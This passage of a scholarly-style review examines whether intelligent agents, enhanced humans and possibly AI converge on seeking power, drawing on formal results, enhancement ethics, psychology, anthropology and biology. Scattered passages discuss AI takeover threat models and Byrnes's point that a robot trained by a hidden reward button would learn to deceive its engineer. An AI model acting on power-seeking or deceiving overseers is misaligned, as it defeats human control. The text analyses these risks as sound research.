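Gallow uses an example to show that this bias can differ greatly from a bias towards power. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. This gives her eleven possible plans, only one of which takes the safe option immediately. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, she will probably pull the trigger. The bias favours acts that might lead to many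 choices, even when they put her survival at risk.

A bias towards having more choices also does not clearly favour removing people. Other agents keep forcing decisions on us, so a world without them might offer Sia fewer choices. Even a real bias can leave the act it favours very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

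Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that how much Sia likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes others. People's desires for different outcomes are related. A woman who wants a house will usually want it whether she pays for it with wages, an inheritance or lottery winnings, and money is useful to her because it leads to the house in all these cases. If she valued each case independently and at random, money would have no general usefulness. So although random desires are a fair test of whether rationality alone leads to power-seeking, they are a poor model of people, and perhaps of any agent that wants the same few things under many circumstances.

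### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He also assumes ignorance of the agent's goals, but he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. His agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent has more power when she can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney proves a different result for each of several meanings of "wider".

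| What the more powerful position offers | How an agent with random goals chooses between the two positions |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely to take the powerful one, but not certain to |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | Almost certain to take the powerful one |
| A counterpart to every lottery the other offers, with different outcomes in the same roles, and more | At least as likely to take the powerful one |
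| A counterpart to every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | More likely to take the powerful one, but not certain to |

Survival usually counts as power in the first of these senses, because a living agent could produce roughly the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, since the agent can always ignore it. Money comes closest to the sense in the second row if it raises the agent's chances of success at whatever she tries. An agent who could get such money would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so.

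The third row gives only a weak result because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway.

The disagreement with Gallow is largely about whether an agent cares how she reached her position. One position can offer every lottery that another offers only if the same outcomes are reachable from both. Suppose that Thorstad's outcomes are "owns a house" and "has a comfortable retirement". A successful bank robbery would then let him do everything he could do before, and more. But if the outcomes also specify whether he is a thief, the robbery removes every outcome available to an honest man, and the results in the top half of the table no longer apply.

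Tarsney recognises that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and says that no goal would then be certain to attract every agent. But he suspects that the weaker results would still hold, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to power-seeking than attracted to it. We do know, however, that many people dislike the methods of gaining power and that some enjoy having it.

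Even without such feelings, power doesn't always tell us which of two positions an agent will prefer. Tarsney proves this with a choice that can be illustrated using ten outcomes. In one position she can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In the other position she can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent, while each of the rest has a probability of about 8 percent. Now compare two kinds of agent:

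| What the agent wants | Chance of a good result if she can rule one outcome out | Chance of a good result if she can make one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

An agent who is easy to please prefers the veto, while one who is hard to please prefers the boost. Without knowing which kind of agent she is more likely to be, nobody can say which position gives her more of the power that agents tend to want. No complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. People differ in this way too. Someone who would be content with almost any life mainly wants protection against disaster, whereas an ambitious composer may put up with poverty for a better chance of writing one great opera.

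This difficulty disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can offer an agent more, and coming close is nearly as good. An agent who could get it might accept large sacrifices or risks if she would otherwise have very little influence, though she would accept less if her life was already going very well. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and usually means giving up a quiet private life.

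### Opportunity, punishment and the few who try

Tarsney's last point supports the main reply to Thorstad. Most people have never had a realistic chance of ruling a country, let alone the world, and anyone who tries may end up in prison or dead, so their restraint could be prudence. Thorstad's bank case removes the fear of punishment by supposing that he would get away with the robbery, but he reports only what he believes he would do, not what people do when nobody can stop them. His claim that most people wouldn't want to rule the world is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and people may want power less when it is out of reach.

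Some people who had the chance to seize power did so. Napoleon Bonaparte took control of France in a coup in 1799 and made himself emperor five years later. George Washington, by contrast, resigned his command in 1783 after winning the Revolutionary War and went home. These examples don't show how common either response is, and neither Thorstad nor Tarsney tries to count cases. People who get near supreme power have often spent years pursuing it, so they are a poor sample of humanity, even though they are the people whose restraint matters most.

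Even Napoleon did much less than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes, since he didn't attempt to disempower humanity permanently. His case does show that human values don't always stop a capable person from taking over a state. It is an example of instrumental convergence only if he wanted power as a means to something else.

The strong claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek catastrophic power, is also stronger than a pessimist needs. A disaster might require only one agent who succeeded. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one person in a thousand would take permanent control of everyone else if given the chance. If ten people picked at random got that chance, the probability that at least one would take it is about 1 percent. With a hundred people it is about 10 percent, and with a thousand about 63 percent. Tarsney makes a similar point about AI, saying that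 a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

This reply answers anyone who infers from ordinary decency that there is no danger, but it doesn't rescue the strong claim. If the danger comes from one person in a thousand, it depends on how that person's values differ from everyone else's. The usefulness of power can't explain why only that person is dangerous, because power would be useful to the other 999 as well.

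### Evidence about people or about agents

Human restraint shows that an agent can be intelligent, have many uses for power and still refuse to do terrible things to get it. So even if power would be useful to an intelligent agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it by any means. But human restraint is much weaker evidence of what most possible agents would do. People share a biology and a long history of having to live with one another, so billions of them provide far less evidence about minds in general than billions of independent cases would.

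Thorstad's own explanation of restraint limits how far we can generalize from it. He would help the old lady because of his genes, his upbringing and what he has learned, and intelligence is at most part of the reason. His case is therefore evidence that a certain kind of development reliably produces scruples. It is relevant to other agents to the extent that they developed in a similar way.

Thorstad thinks that AI systems trained on human writing may qualify. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Although he describes GPT-4o as far from the best model available, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the system could recognise a moral objection. It is weaker evidence of what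 the system would do with real power, since someone can explain why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

A more general doubt is whether we can infer anything from an agent's conduct before saying what it means for an act to serve a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. The paper questions whether this account or the main alternative can support the dangerous form of the thesis. In Thorstad's bank example, robbery would, on the probability account, promote his goal of having money and set back his goal of living in a fair society, but the account wouldn't determine which goal should settle the matter.

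Human conduct is much better evidence about enhanced people than about machines. Enhanced people would have human parents and upbringings, and those enhanced as adults would already have formed most of their scruples. But the evidence comes from people who live among rough equals, so we can't infer from it how well the same scruples would hold up in someone whom nobody else could outwit or restrain.

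## Opposed views of enhanced people who keep human motives

Writers on human enhancement mostly expect enhanced people to keep human motives. An enhanced woman would still have parents and friends, and would still feel pride, shame and affection. But people with human motives have also run secret police forces, so writers disagree about whether keeping those motives is reassuring.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on modest enhancement

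Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people to work on the alignment problem, which is how to build a very capable AI with the goals its makers intended. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the site of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the problem is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they thought they were close to turning lead into gold. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves.

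They argue that enhanced people would be safer than a clever machine because humans come "pre-aligned". The smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, they say, and enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. They make this claim only about modest enhancement. Enhanced researchers would need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, but they wouldn't have to become superintelligences themselves and keep their characters intact while their minds grew millions of times larger.

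Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker problem remains, because people who act on behalf of others have interests of their own, and this matters more when their task is to create a superintelligence. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic and charitable to begin with, if enhancement is slow, and if the people work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab, and say that preventing one wouldn't necessarily be easy, only more feasible than controlling a machine whose mind nobody understands.

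The first condition is hard to combine with the most likely method of enhancement. The blogger TsviBT, who works on enhancement and favours it, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) that genetic methods used before birth are probably the most feasible way to achieve large gains in intelligence. Nobody can observe whether an embryo is charitable, so the organisers would have to wait until the children grew up and then recruit the kindest. Those they turned away would be just as intelligent.

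Even with adults, if an enhancement programme requires a reputation for altruism, anyone who wants to be enhanced has a reason to seem kind, whatever they plan to do afterwards. A long record of generosity from before the programme existed would be better evidence of altruism.

Slow enhancement would let the organisers check whether people's characters had changed before going further, though with embryos each check could take twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such delays. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, and imagine the enhanced researchers working for years or decades.

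### Byrnes on the wish for approval

"Pre-aligned" describes how people behave but not why. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an explanation. He expects future AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly, and he thinks anyone who expects this should be able to say why humans mostly don't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he rejects the common answer that people just aren't smart and reflective enough. If that answer were right, enhancement might make people ruthless by removing that limitation.

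Byrnes thinks the brain has dozens of innate rewards and penalties, such as pleasure in eating when hungry. One of them, which he calls approval reward, responds to how other people seem to feel about us. A woman talking to her friend Zoe feels good if Zoe seems pleased with her and bad if Zoe seems displeased. She then comes to feel the same way when Zoe is absent and she only imagines what Zoe would think. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a typical person might imagine others' reactions this way 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He says the feeling this produces is sometimes called pride.

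He contrasts this with an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. Byrnes expects that robot to learn to want the engineer to see it following rules, and to deceive the engineer when that works better. The button responds only to outward behaviour, whereas approval reward also responds to a person's thoughts. Someone who plans to steal from a colleague may picture her friends' disgust and feel bad before she has done anything, even if she is sure nobody will find out. Byrnes compares this to the fear a person might feel while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately remove the fear.

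If Byrnes is right, approval reward affects which useful means people pursue. He describes an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she plans to be a doctor in fifteen years. He thinks what motivates her now is almost always the pleasure of doing what people she admires would approve of. Likewise, someone saving for a car takes pride in saving and tells friends about it. On this account, people readily pursue education and savings, which their friends respect, but seldom begin a plan whose first step would shock everyone they know. This would explain why Thorstad saves money but doesn't rob banks.

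Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain why people often let their goals change instead of preserving them. He thinks people mostly get their views about which desires they ought to have from what their friends and idols would admire, and friends often admire someone who grows and changes her mind.

The mechanism also matters for whole societies. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and that this lets them keep the remaining 1 percent under control. He doesn't think checks and balances could control them alone, because a good constitution doesn't make a deeply corrupt country work like Switzerland. He also recalls a former boss he considers a sociopath, who rose to great power in a country with working institutions.

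An AI without anything like approval reward would have no such feelings to stop it using people as a resource. Byrnes expects AI systems built on reinforcement learning to lack it unless programmers deliberately add it, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. Language models learn from human writing and show some of the behaviour that approval reward produces in people. He takes no position on whether this would last as they became more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with general human abilities. But enhanced people would have approval reward from the start, unless the enhancement damaged it.

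### When approval stops restraining people

Byrnes's account fits much everyday experience, but it is a hypothesis. He acknowledges that, to his knowledge, scientists have not yet identified the groups of brain cells that are supposed to tell friends from enemies. Even if the mechanism exists, it makes people want the approval of their own circle, which doesn't necessarily make them good. Byrnes remarks that following norms can mean being ruthless as well as honest, depending on whom a person looks up to. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore what forty-year-olds think. Enhanced people might similarly care mostly about the opinions of other enhanced people.

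He also says that other people's disapproval may not hurt if we pay them no attention, see them as enemies or think them unimportant. A person who could outthink everyone around her might come to see their objections much as adults see the complaints of small children. Power makes this worse because powerful people can choose their company, and approval reward leads them to choose people who flatter them. Their companions want approval too, especially from someone important, so even an independent-minded adviser feels pressure to please.

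Approval reward can also make people ambitious. Byrnes counts status-seeking, credit-seeking and blame-avoidance among its effects. A scientist may want fame because admiration feels good, rather than as a means to something else. But Byrnes notes that wanting to impress a real person in the future is a goal like any other, and it gives her the usual instrumental reasons to protect herself and gather what she needs.

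The same proposed circuit may produce cruelty. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides its effects into four rewards: sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Schadenfreude reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and provocation reward makes it pleasant to upset an enemy. An enhanced person who kept all her human feelings would keep these two as well.

Some people are also less subject to approval reward than others. Byrnes thinks that sociopaths feel it weakly or not at all, and that unusually "agentic" people, who readily act on unconventional plans, can be somewhat like the goal-directed agents of AI theory. An ambitious research programme might well attract such people. One commenter on his post reports that he deliberately replaced the imagined audience in his head with a fictional character, and then began to feel pride in selfish acts. This is a single anecdote, but someone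 who understood her own mind much better than we understand ours might find this easier.

So the reassuring view holds only if enhanced people's brains stay unchanged and they go on living among others whose opinions matter to them.

### Persson and Savulescu on ability without morality

The moral philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think that ordinary human motives are already inadequate. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), they defend an argument they first made in 2008. For most of history, people lived in small groups with simple tools, and their moral feelings suit that life. They tend to care strongly about their own group and much less about outsiders. Technology now lets a few people cause enormous harm, and cognitive enhancement would speed up the science that makes this possible. Even if only a tiny fraction of people would cause such harm, a large population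 will include some of them. Persson and Savulescu conclude that raising intelligence is in one respect a change for the worse until we can also make people more altruistic and just.

A central premise is that causing harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good. A driver in a busy town could kill several pedestrians on any day, but most drivers never get a chance to save as many lives, because they can only save people who are already in danger. A human life also depends on many conditions. Removing any one of them can end it, but a rescuer supplies only one of those it needs to continue. A superpower with nuclear weapons could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, but nobody could guarantee that such life would last forever.

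The philosopher John Harris called this premise "manifestly absurd". He pointed out that people have stopped terrorist attacks and that a vaccine can permanently end a disease. He added that if a madman could destroy the world in an instant, someone else could save it as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year programme covering every country, while spreading it takes much less medical knowledge. They add that killing the madman would prevent only one catastrophe, and another might follow the next day. Their argument is stronger, since Harris's examples show only that rescue is sometimes possible.

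Harris's objection to the remedy is better. Stupidity and incompetence can be as dangerous as wickedness, and he thinks clearer thinking would help people deal with both, as he believes education has helped reduce racism. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but answer that people often know what is right and fail to do it. Harris himself says we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. If someone already understands that she ought to give up an unfair advantage, she may need a stronger motive to do it rather than further argument.

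Other critics worry about the harm that delay could do. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, discuss Harris's complaint that the argument seems to support delaying scientific progress that would save lives. They argue that such a delay would also threaten the development of moral enhancement itself. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, likewise warns of the danger of holding back. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to halt cognitive enhancement, which might help scientists find ways of improving morality in time. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement. But they admit that biological moral enhancement isn't imminent and might come too late, so cognitive enhancement could still come first, as they fear.

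Moral enhancement may also be hard to define. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, objects that calling a change in someone's emotions "moral enhancement" presupposes a contested account of acting morally. On that account, he says, alcohol and ecstasy could make people more moral. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* challenges the division between cognitive and moral enhancement, arguing that anyone who aims to improve a person's thinking must also aim at certain moral goods, because good thinking depends on them. This might be true of good thinking in the full sense, but selecting embryos for higher IQ could raise scores without supplying those goods.

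### The same premise, used in favour of enhancement

TsviBT agrees that harm is easier than help but draws the opposite conclusion. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he observes that anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but successful surgery takes a great deal of knowledge. Good outcomes usually need more ideas than bad ones. He infers that extra intelligence should help people pursuing good outcomes more than people pursuing bad ones, because those pursuing good outcomes are short of the ideas they need.

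A calculation with invented numbers shows what this argument gets right. Suppose a million people have normally distributed IQs with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. One in 10,000 wants to cause mass harm, regardless of intelligence, and a protective discovery requires an IQ of at least 160. Now suppose everyone gains 30 points.

| Number of people | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
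| Able to make the protective discovery | 32 | 22,750 |
| Malicious and able to cause a harm that needs an IQ of 130 | 2 | 50 |
| Malicious and able to cause a harm that needs an IQ of 160 | Almost certainly none | 2 |

The number of possible protectors grows about 700-fold, while the number of malicious people capable of the easier harm grows about 22-fold, which favours TsviBT. But the last row favours Persson and Savulescu, because enhancement creates a threat that hardly existed before. The growth in protectors may also overstate the benefit. If the original 32 would have made the discovery anyway, the rest mostly make it happen sooner, and the discovery then has to work against every attacker. Extra intelligence is more clearly good where the harm is already easy to cause and the protection doesn't exist yet.

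### Malevolent people and how to screen for them

The one-in-10,000 figure was arbitrary, and the danger also depends on who gains power. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, point out that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They fear that people with these traits could damage humanity's long-term future, for example by worsening international conflict. They also fear that advanced technology such as brain emulation would let such people do far more harm.

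Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for people who have at least some of these traits to a very high degree. Slight tendencies are common, and many people enjoy it when a political opponent suffers a minor mishap. Very few would take pleasure in watching torture or would kill former friends just to consolidate their power. Someone who enjoys torture wants cruelty for its own sake, whereas someone who kills friends for power uses murder as a means. The strong version of instrumental convergence predicts roughly this second kind of behavior, but the killer's lack of scruple explains more of it than the usefulness of power does.

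Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests that people can't easily manipulate and using them to screen candidates for jobs such as head of government or chief executive. They think it might be particularly important to select against psychopathic and sadistic tendencies in genetically enhanced, highly intelligent people, though they warn that this could have serious unintended effects. A later post, *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, proposes using such tests before hiring or promotion, either with a fixed cut-off or just to inform the decision.

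Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 candidates for an enhanced research team are malevolent. A test detects nine of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the others. It rejects 108 people, 99 of them unfairly, and passes 892, one of whom is malevolent. If the organisers pick a team of 50 at random from those who passed, the chance that it includes the malevolent candidate is about 6 percent. Without the test, the chance of including at least one malevolent candidate would be 40 percent.

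This is a large improvement, but a real test would tend to miss the best deceivers rather than people at random, and enhancement might make people better at deceiving. *Reimagining malevolence* adds that existing measures pick out the most conspicuously harmful people. Many of these measures treat impulsiveness as a key sign of psychopathy, although a patient psychopath may do more harm over time, and very violent people tend to end up in prison or dead. According to *What is malevolence?*, malevolent traits can be hard to recognise and are compatible with moral convictions. Visible altruism, the quality Yudkowsky and Soares look for, would therefore be an imperfect guide even if nobody was pretending.

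### TsviBT's reasons against and in favour

In two essays, TsviBT considers whether enhancement would make AI more or less likely to destroy humanity. He intends to keep working on enhancement. He says many of the objections in his second essay are untrue or misleadingly put, though some give him real pause. Several of the objections would matter even to someone with no interest in AI.

One objection is that the first people to use enhancement may be unusually willing to break norms. There are good reasons for caution, so those who go ahead will include many people who tend to ignore such reasons. Parents who choose it may be overconfident, or keen to enlist their children in a cause. The children might also become overconfident from always being the cleverest people around, and misjudge when breaking a rule is acceptable. If others persecuted them, they might become selfish or reckless.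 All of this could happen even if intelligence itself corrupted no one. The selection effect should weaken as enhancement becomes ordinary, since cautious people would then use it too.

TsviBT also considers an early cohort that forms a close community. Its members might make the same mistakes at the same time and do less to correct one another, and everyone else might trust them too much. They might then persuade society to let them do something dangerous. This risk is much like the problem with approval reward, since a close community could supply all the admiration its members want.

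Society might also struggle to regulate people so far outside its experience. TsviBT mentions the difficulty of teaching them values, understanding what they are doing, noticing when they lie and punishing them when they behave badly. The balance could shift suddenly, because rule-breakers only have to become good enough to stay ahead of enforcers. He compares this to tax evasion.

Finally, ability might grow faster than wisdom. TsviBT imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. IQ is easier to raise because it is fairly easy to measure, and wisdom may not rise with it. A commenter notes that millions of people have very high IQs but almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, and concludes that good judgement about large problems may have little to do with intelligence.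 However, many of those people may disagree about the risk.

TsviBT's reasons in favour answer some of these points:

| Reason against | Reason in favour that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Early users may break norms | A richer society could treat very clever children better, so fewer of them would turn against it |
| An early cohort may concentrate power | With wide access, the law-abiding majority would gain ability too |
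| Society may be unable to regulate enhanced people | More ability and wealth would give institutions more resources for oversight |
| Ability may outrun wisdom | Judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, which more intelligence should help with |

The second and third replies depend on wide access. TsviBT argues that if only a few people have an empowering technology, they may escape regulation or misbehave, whereas if everyone has it, the majority can still restrain the minority. But he says that most people alive today wouldn't gain much from enhancement. If enhancement happens before birth, the first enhanced adults will live under laws made and enforced by older, unenhanced people. Even with wide access, enhanced people wouldn't become a majority until several decades later, and the danger from an early cohort would come before then.

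He also uses Bostrom's reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make humanity safer. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. TsviBT says this isn't really a proof, and his second essay includes a reply to it. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them. If this reply is right, it counts most strongly against sudden enhancement and supports Yudkowsky and Soares's condition that enhancement should be slow.

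### Which worries depend on power being useful

Most of these dangers would exist even if instrumental convergence were false. Persson and Savulescu worry mainly about people who want to do harm or care too little about preventing it. A sadist wants to hurt people, and an overconfident scientist may cause a disaster while trying to help. A danger depends on instrumental convergence if people with very different final goals would pose it because control would help them achieve any of those goals.

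| Worry | Main source of the danger | Role of instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| A power grab by an enhanced team | Control would help members with many different aims | Central, if they want power as a means |
| Malicious use of new weapons | A wish to cause harm | Little or none |
| A sadistic or psychopathic leader | Cruelty and lack of scruple | Secondary |
| A cohort that loves status | Ambition for its own sake | Little, until members need resources to gain status |
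| Norm-breaking and excessive confidence | Poor judgement | Little or none |
| Weak regulation | Fewer obstacles to any kind of misconduct | Makes seeking power less costly |

Tests for sadism would help against sadists, and better judgement against overconfidence, but neither would remove the reasons a sane and careful person might have for wanting control. Even a kind person could have such reasons. A woman who sincerely wanted to end poverty could do more to achieve that if she controlled the world's governments, and if she were much cleverer than the people running them, she might be right to think she would make better decisions.

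Approval reward would restrain her if she cared what those governments and their citizens thought of her, but less so if everyone she admired shared her plan. She would pass a test for malevolence and meet the condition that team members be visibly altruistic. Of Yudkowsky and Soares's three conditions, only the well-designed institution would directly limit what she could do, and it would have to keep working even after she became better than its designers at finding ways around it.

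## Whether people, animals, firms and states seek power as a means

A careful and kind person could have good reasons to want control, but it doesn't follow that real people seek power for such reasons. When a chief executive buys a rival company, an outsider can't tell his motive from the purchase alone. He may have worked out that a larger firm would earn more, he may enjoy running something big, or he may have the job only because his board promotes people who buy companies.

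### Three causes of the same behaviour

In the strict sense, instrumental convergence covers only the executive who reasons that a larger firm would serve some other goal. It does not cover an evolved liking for status or control. If people's high-ranking ancestors left more descendants, people may have inherited a taste for rank much as they inherited a taste for sugar. Rank helped those ancestors have descendants, but someone who wants no children can still enjoy rank for its own sake.

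Selection can put people who want power in charge, even if most people hardly care about it. If a party always chooses the candidate who campaigns hardest, its leaders will want power more than its members do.

| Cause | What happens once power stops serving the agent's other goals | A further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that power is useful | The pursuit stops | The agent accepts a cheaper substitute, and pursues unfamiliar kinds of power once it sees a use for them |
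| An evolved liking for status or control | The pursuit continues | The agent gives up other things for power that brings nothing else |
| Selection of power-seekers | It depends on the motives of those selected | Leaders chosen by lot seek less power than leaders who competed for the job |

The most natural test of whether an agent seeks something as a means is whether it stops once it has enough, but this test can mislead in both directions. A dog stops eating when it is full without having reasoned about nutrition, because evolution can build a stopping point into an appetite. Behavior in situations the agent's ancestors never met is better evidence of reasoning, because an inherited rule is likely to fail there. Someone may also have good reasons to hold on to power long after it has served its first purpose. The Roman historian Suetonius reports that Julius Caesar feared prosecution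 if he gave up his command. A ruler in that position still needs power to protect himself from the enemies he made while gaining it.

### What people want power for

A promotion can give a manager both influence over more people and autonomy, with fewer people directing her. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) asked which of the two makes people want power (*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*). People who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting it. Gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power, while gaining influence did not.

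Some of the studies were correlational, so they can't show whether the wish for autonomy caused the wish for power. In others, Lammers and colleagues manipulated the wish for autonomy and got consistent results, which makes it harder to dismiss the finding as a side effect of personality or culture.

The drop in desire is close to what the strict thesis predicts. If a woman wants a senior post only so that nobody can overrule her, she should lose interest in it once she has that freedom elsewhere. In *Power and Choice*, Inesi, Botti, Dubois and colleagues (2011) found something similar with choice, meaning control over one's own outcomes. They proposed that power and choice both satisfy a need for personal control, so people who lack one should want more of the other. They also predicted a threshold above which people who have one gain little from the other. The Association for Psychological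 Science's *It's All About Control* reports that people with an abundance of choice don't strive as much for power.

People could want autonomy as a means, since almost any plan goes better if nobody can veto it, or they could just dislike taking orders. These studies can't separate the two motives, because either would fade once people had autonomy.

Economics experiments give some support to the second motive. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that people value the right to make a decision for its own sake, and so may keep it even when giving it up would pay them more. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) point instead to an illusion of control, in which people overestimate how much their own decisions will improve the result. Keeping control for that reason would be instrumental reasoning based on a false belief. Better information would correct that belief, but it would not stop people from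 valuing the right to decide for its own sake.

In their careers, people may hold a second false belief, that more power will bring more freedom. In *Does influence beget autonomy?*, Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017) looked more closely at the link that earlier research had found between influence and autonomy. In their three samples, of 298, 498 and 266 people, high influence did not go with high autonomy. A head of department, for example, directs many people but also answers to her superiors, her staff and the accountants. If she took the job to be free and finds that she isn't, she may conclude that she needs the next promotion. Her desire for power would then keep growing even though she wanted it only as a means, and an observer who applied the stopping test would wrongly think that she loved power for its own sake.

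These findings are mostly reassuring. A person who wants to be free of her boss doesn't need to be anyone else's boss, and savings or a freelance job might serve her better. But the studies describe people in general, who may care about influence much less than the few who get near supreme power. A person's wish for autonomy is also harmless only where something other than her own power protects that autonomy. If she is surrounded by people who might enslave her, she is secure only if she can stop them.

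### How forager bands hold down a would-be chief

People lived for most of their history in small bands of foragers, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that these bands kept themselves equal on purpose. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, Boehm (1993) described egalitarian societies as reverse dominance hierarchies, in which followers dominate their leaders. He thought the members shared an ethos that disapproves of hierarchy, and of bossy leaders in particular, and used it to control those leaders. Their methods range from ridicule and disobedience to desertion and, in extreme cases, killing. Other scholars had attributed the equality to ecology or to social conditions that produce it automatically, but Boehm objected that egalitarian societies exist in a wide variety of settings.

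*The Inverted Pyramid* (2011), a review of Boehm's later book *Hierarchy in the Forest*, quotes a Kalahari forager as saying that when a young man kills a lot of meat, he may start to think of himself as a chief and the others as his servants. The others can't accept this, so they tell him that his kill is a bag of bones and hardly worth carrying home. Boehm claims in the book that this political style is highly predictable wherever people live in small, self-governing groups.

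All this effort is evidence that somebody wants to dominate. A review in American Scientist describes Boehm's view that subordinates have to be vigilant and aggressive as a group to keep would-be dominants in check. They would hardly bother if nobody ever tried to dominate. The effort is weaker evidence about how common the wish is. If one adult in twenty had it, about 79 percent of bands with thirty adults would contain at least one such person, so most bands would need the custom even though most people were content to be equals.

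The drive for rank that egalitarian bands restrain looks more like an inherited desire than a calculation that rank is useful. Boehm points out that the African great apes, which share an ancestor with humans, have marked dominance hierarchies, as do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states. He treats egalitarian bands as the exception that needs explaining. If people sought rank only because they reasoned that it was useful, their resemblance to chimpanzees and gorillas would be a coincidence.

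The restraint itself fits the strict thesis much better. One member of a band may care most about hunting, another about her children and a third about his reputation as a storyteller, but a bully could spoil all three lives, so they share a reason to combine against him. People with different final goals therefore converge on the same means, which is keeping enough joint strength to stay free, and as a result nobody rules. The restraint also fits what Lammers and colleagues found about autonomy, since the foragers use their power over a leader mainly to stop him from giving orders.

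These checks work only in some circumstances. A coalition of ordinary people can restrain a strong man only while they are stronger together than he is, and people can desert him only if they have somewhere to go. Where a leader controls stored food or pays armed men, ridicule may not be enough. Boehm thought that any reverse dominance hierarchy contained a potentially explosive political tension, and that this bears on how states first formed. The later return of hierarchy on a vast scale gives him some support. The forager evidence therefore suggests that the wish to dominate is old but can be restrained, mostly by other people.

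### A sunbird's territory

Animals allow a cleaner test, because biologists can sometimes measure what an animal gains and loses by controlling a resource. The golden-winged sunbird is a small African bird that lives mainly on nectar. A male may claim a patch of flowers and chase other birds away, which gives him more nectar per flower. According to Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, Frank Gill and Larry Wolf found in 1975 that defending a territory brings a net gain when nectar is scarce and a net loss when it is plentiful.

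The College of the Holy Cross lecture notes *Modeling Resource Competition* reproduce the calculation. Sunbirds suit it because they store so little energy that a day without food can kill them. Here is one bird's time and energy budget for a day in late March. The hours are the energy used divided by the hourly rate, assuming that catching insects uses as much energy per hour as chasing intruders.

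| Activity | Hours | Energy per hour (kcal) | Energy used (kcal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 14.0 | 0.4 | 5.65 |
| Sitting | 6.5 | 0.4 | 2.59 |
| Foraging | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.99 |
| Catching insects and changing perch | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.14 |
| Chasing intruders | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| Total | 24.0 | | 13.06 |

The bird therefore needs about 13 kilocalories, or 13,000 calories, a day. A microlitre of nectar supplies 0.7 calories, and emptying a flower takes 1.5 seconds. If each flower holds 1 microlitre, the bird must visit about 18,600 flowers, which takes 7.74 hours of the 10 it is awake. If each flower holds V microlitres, the bird needs 7.74/V hours.

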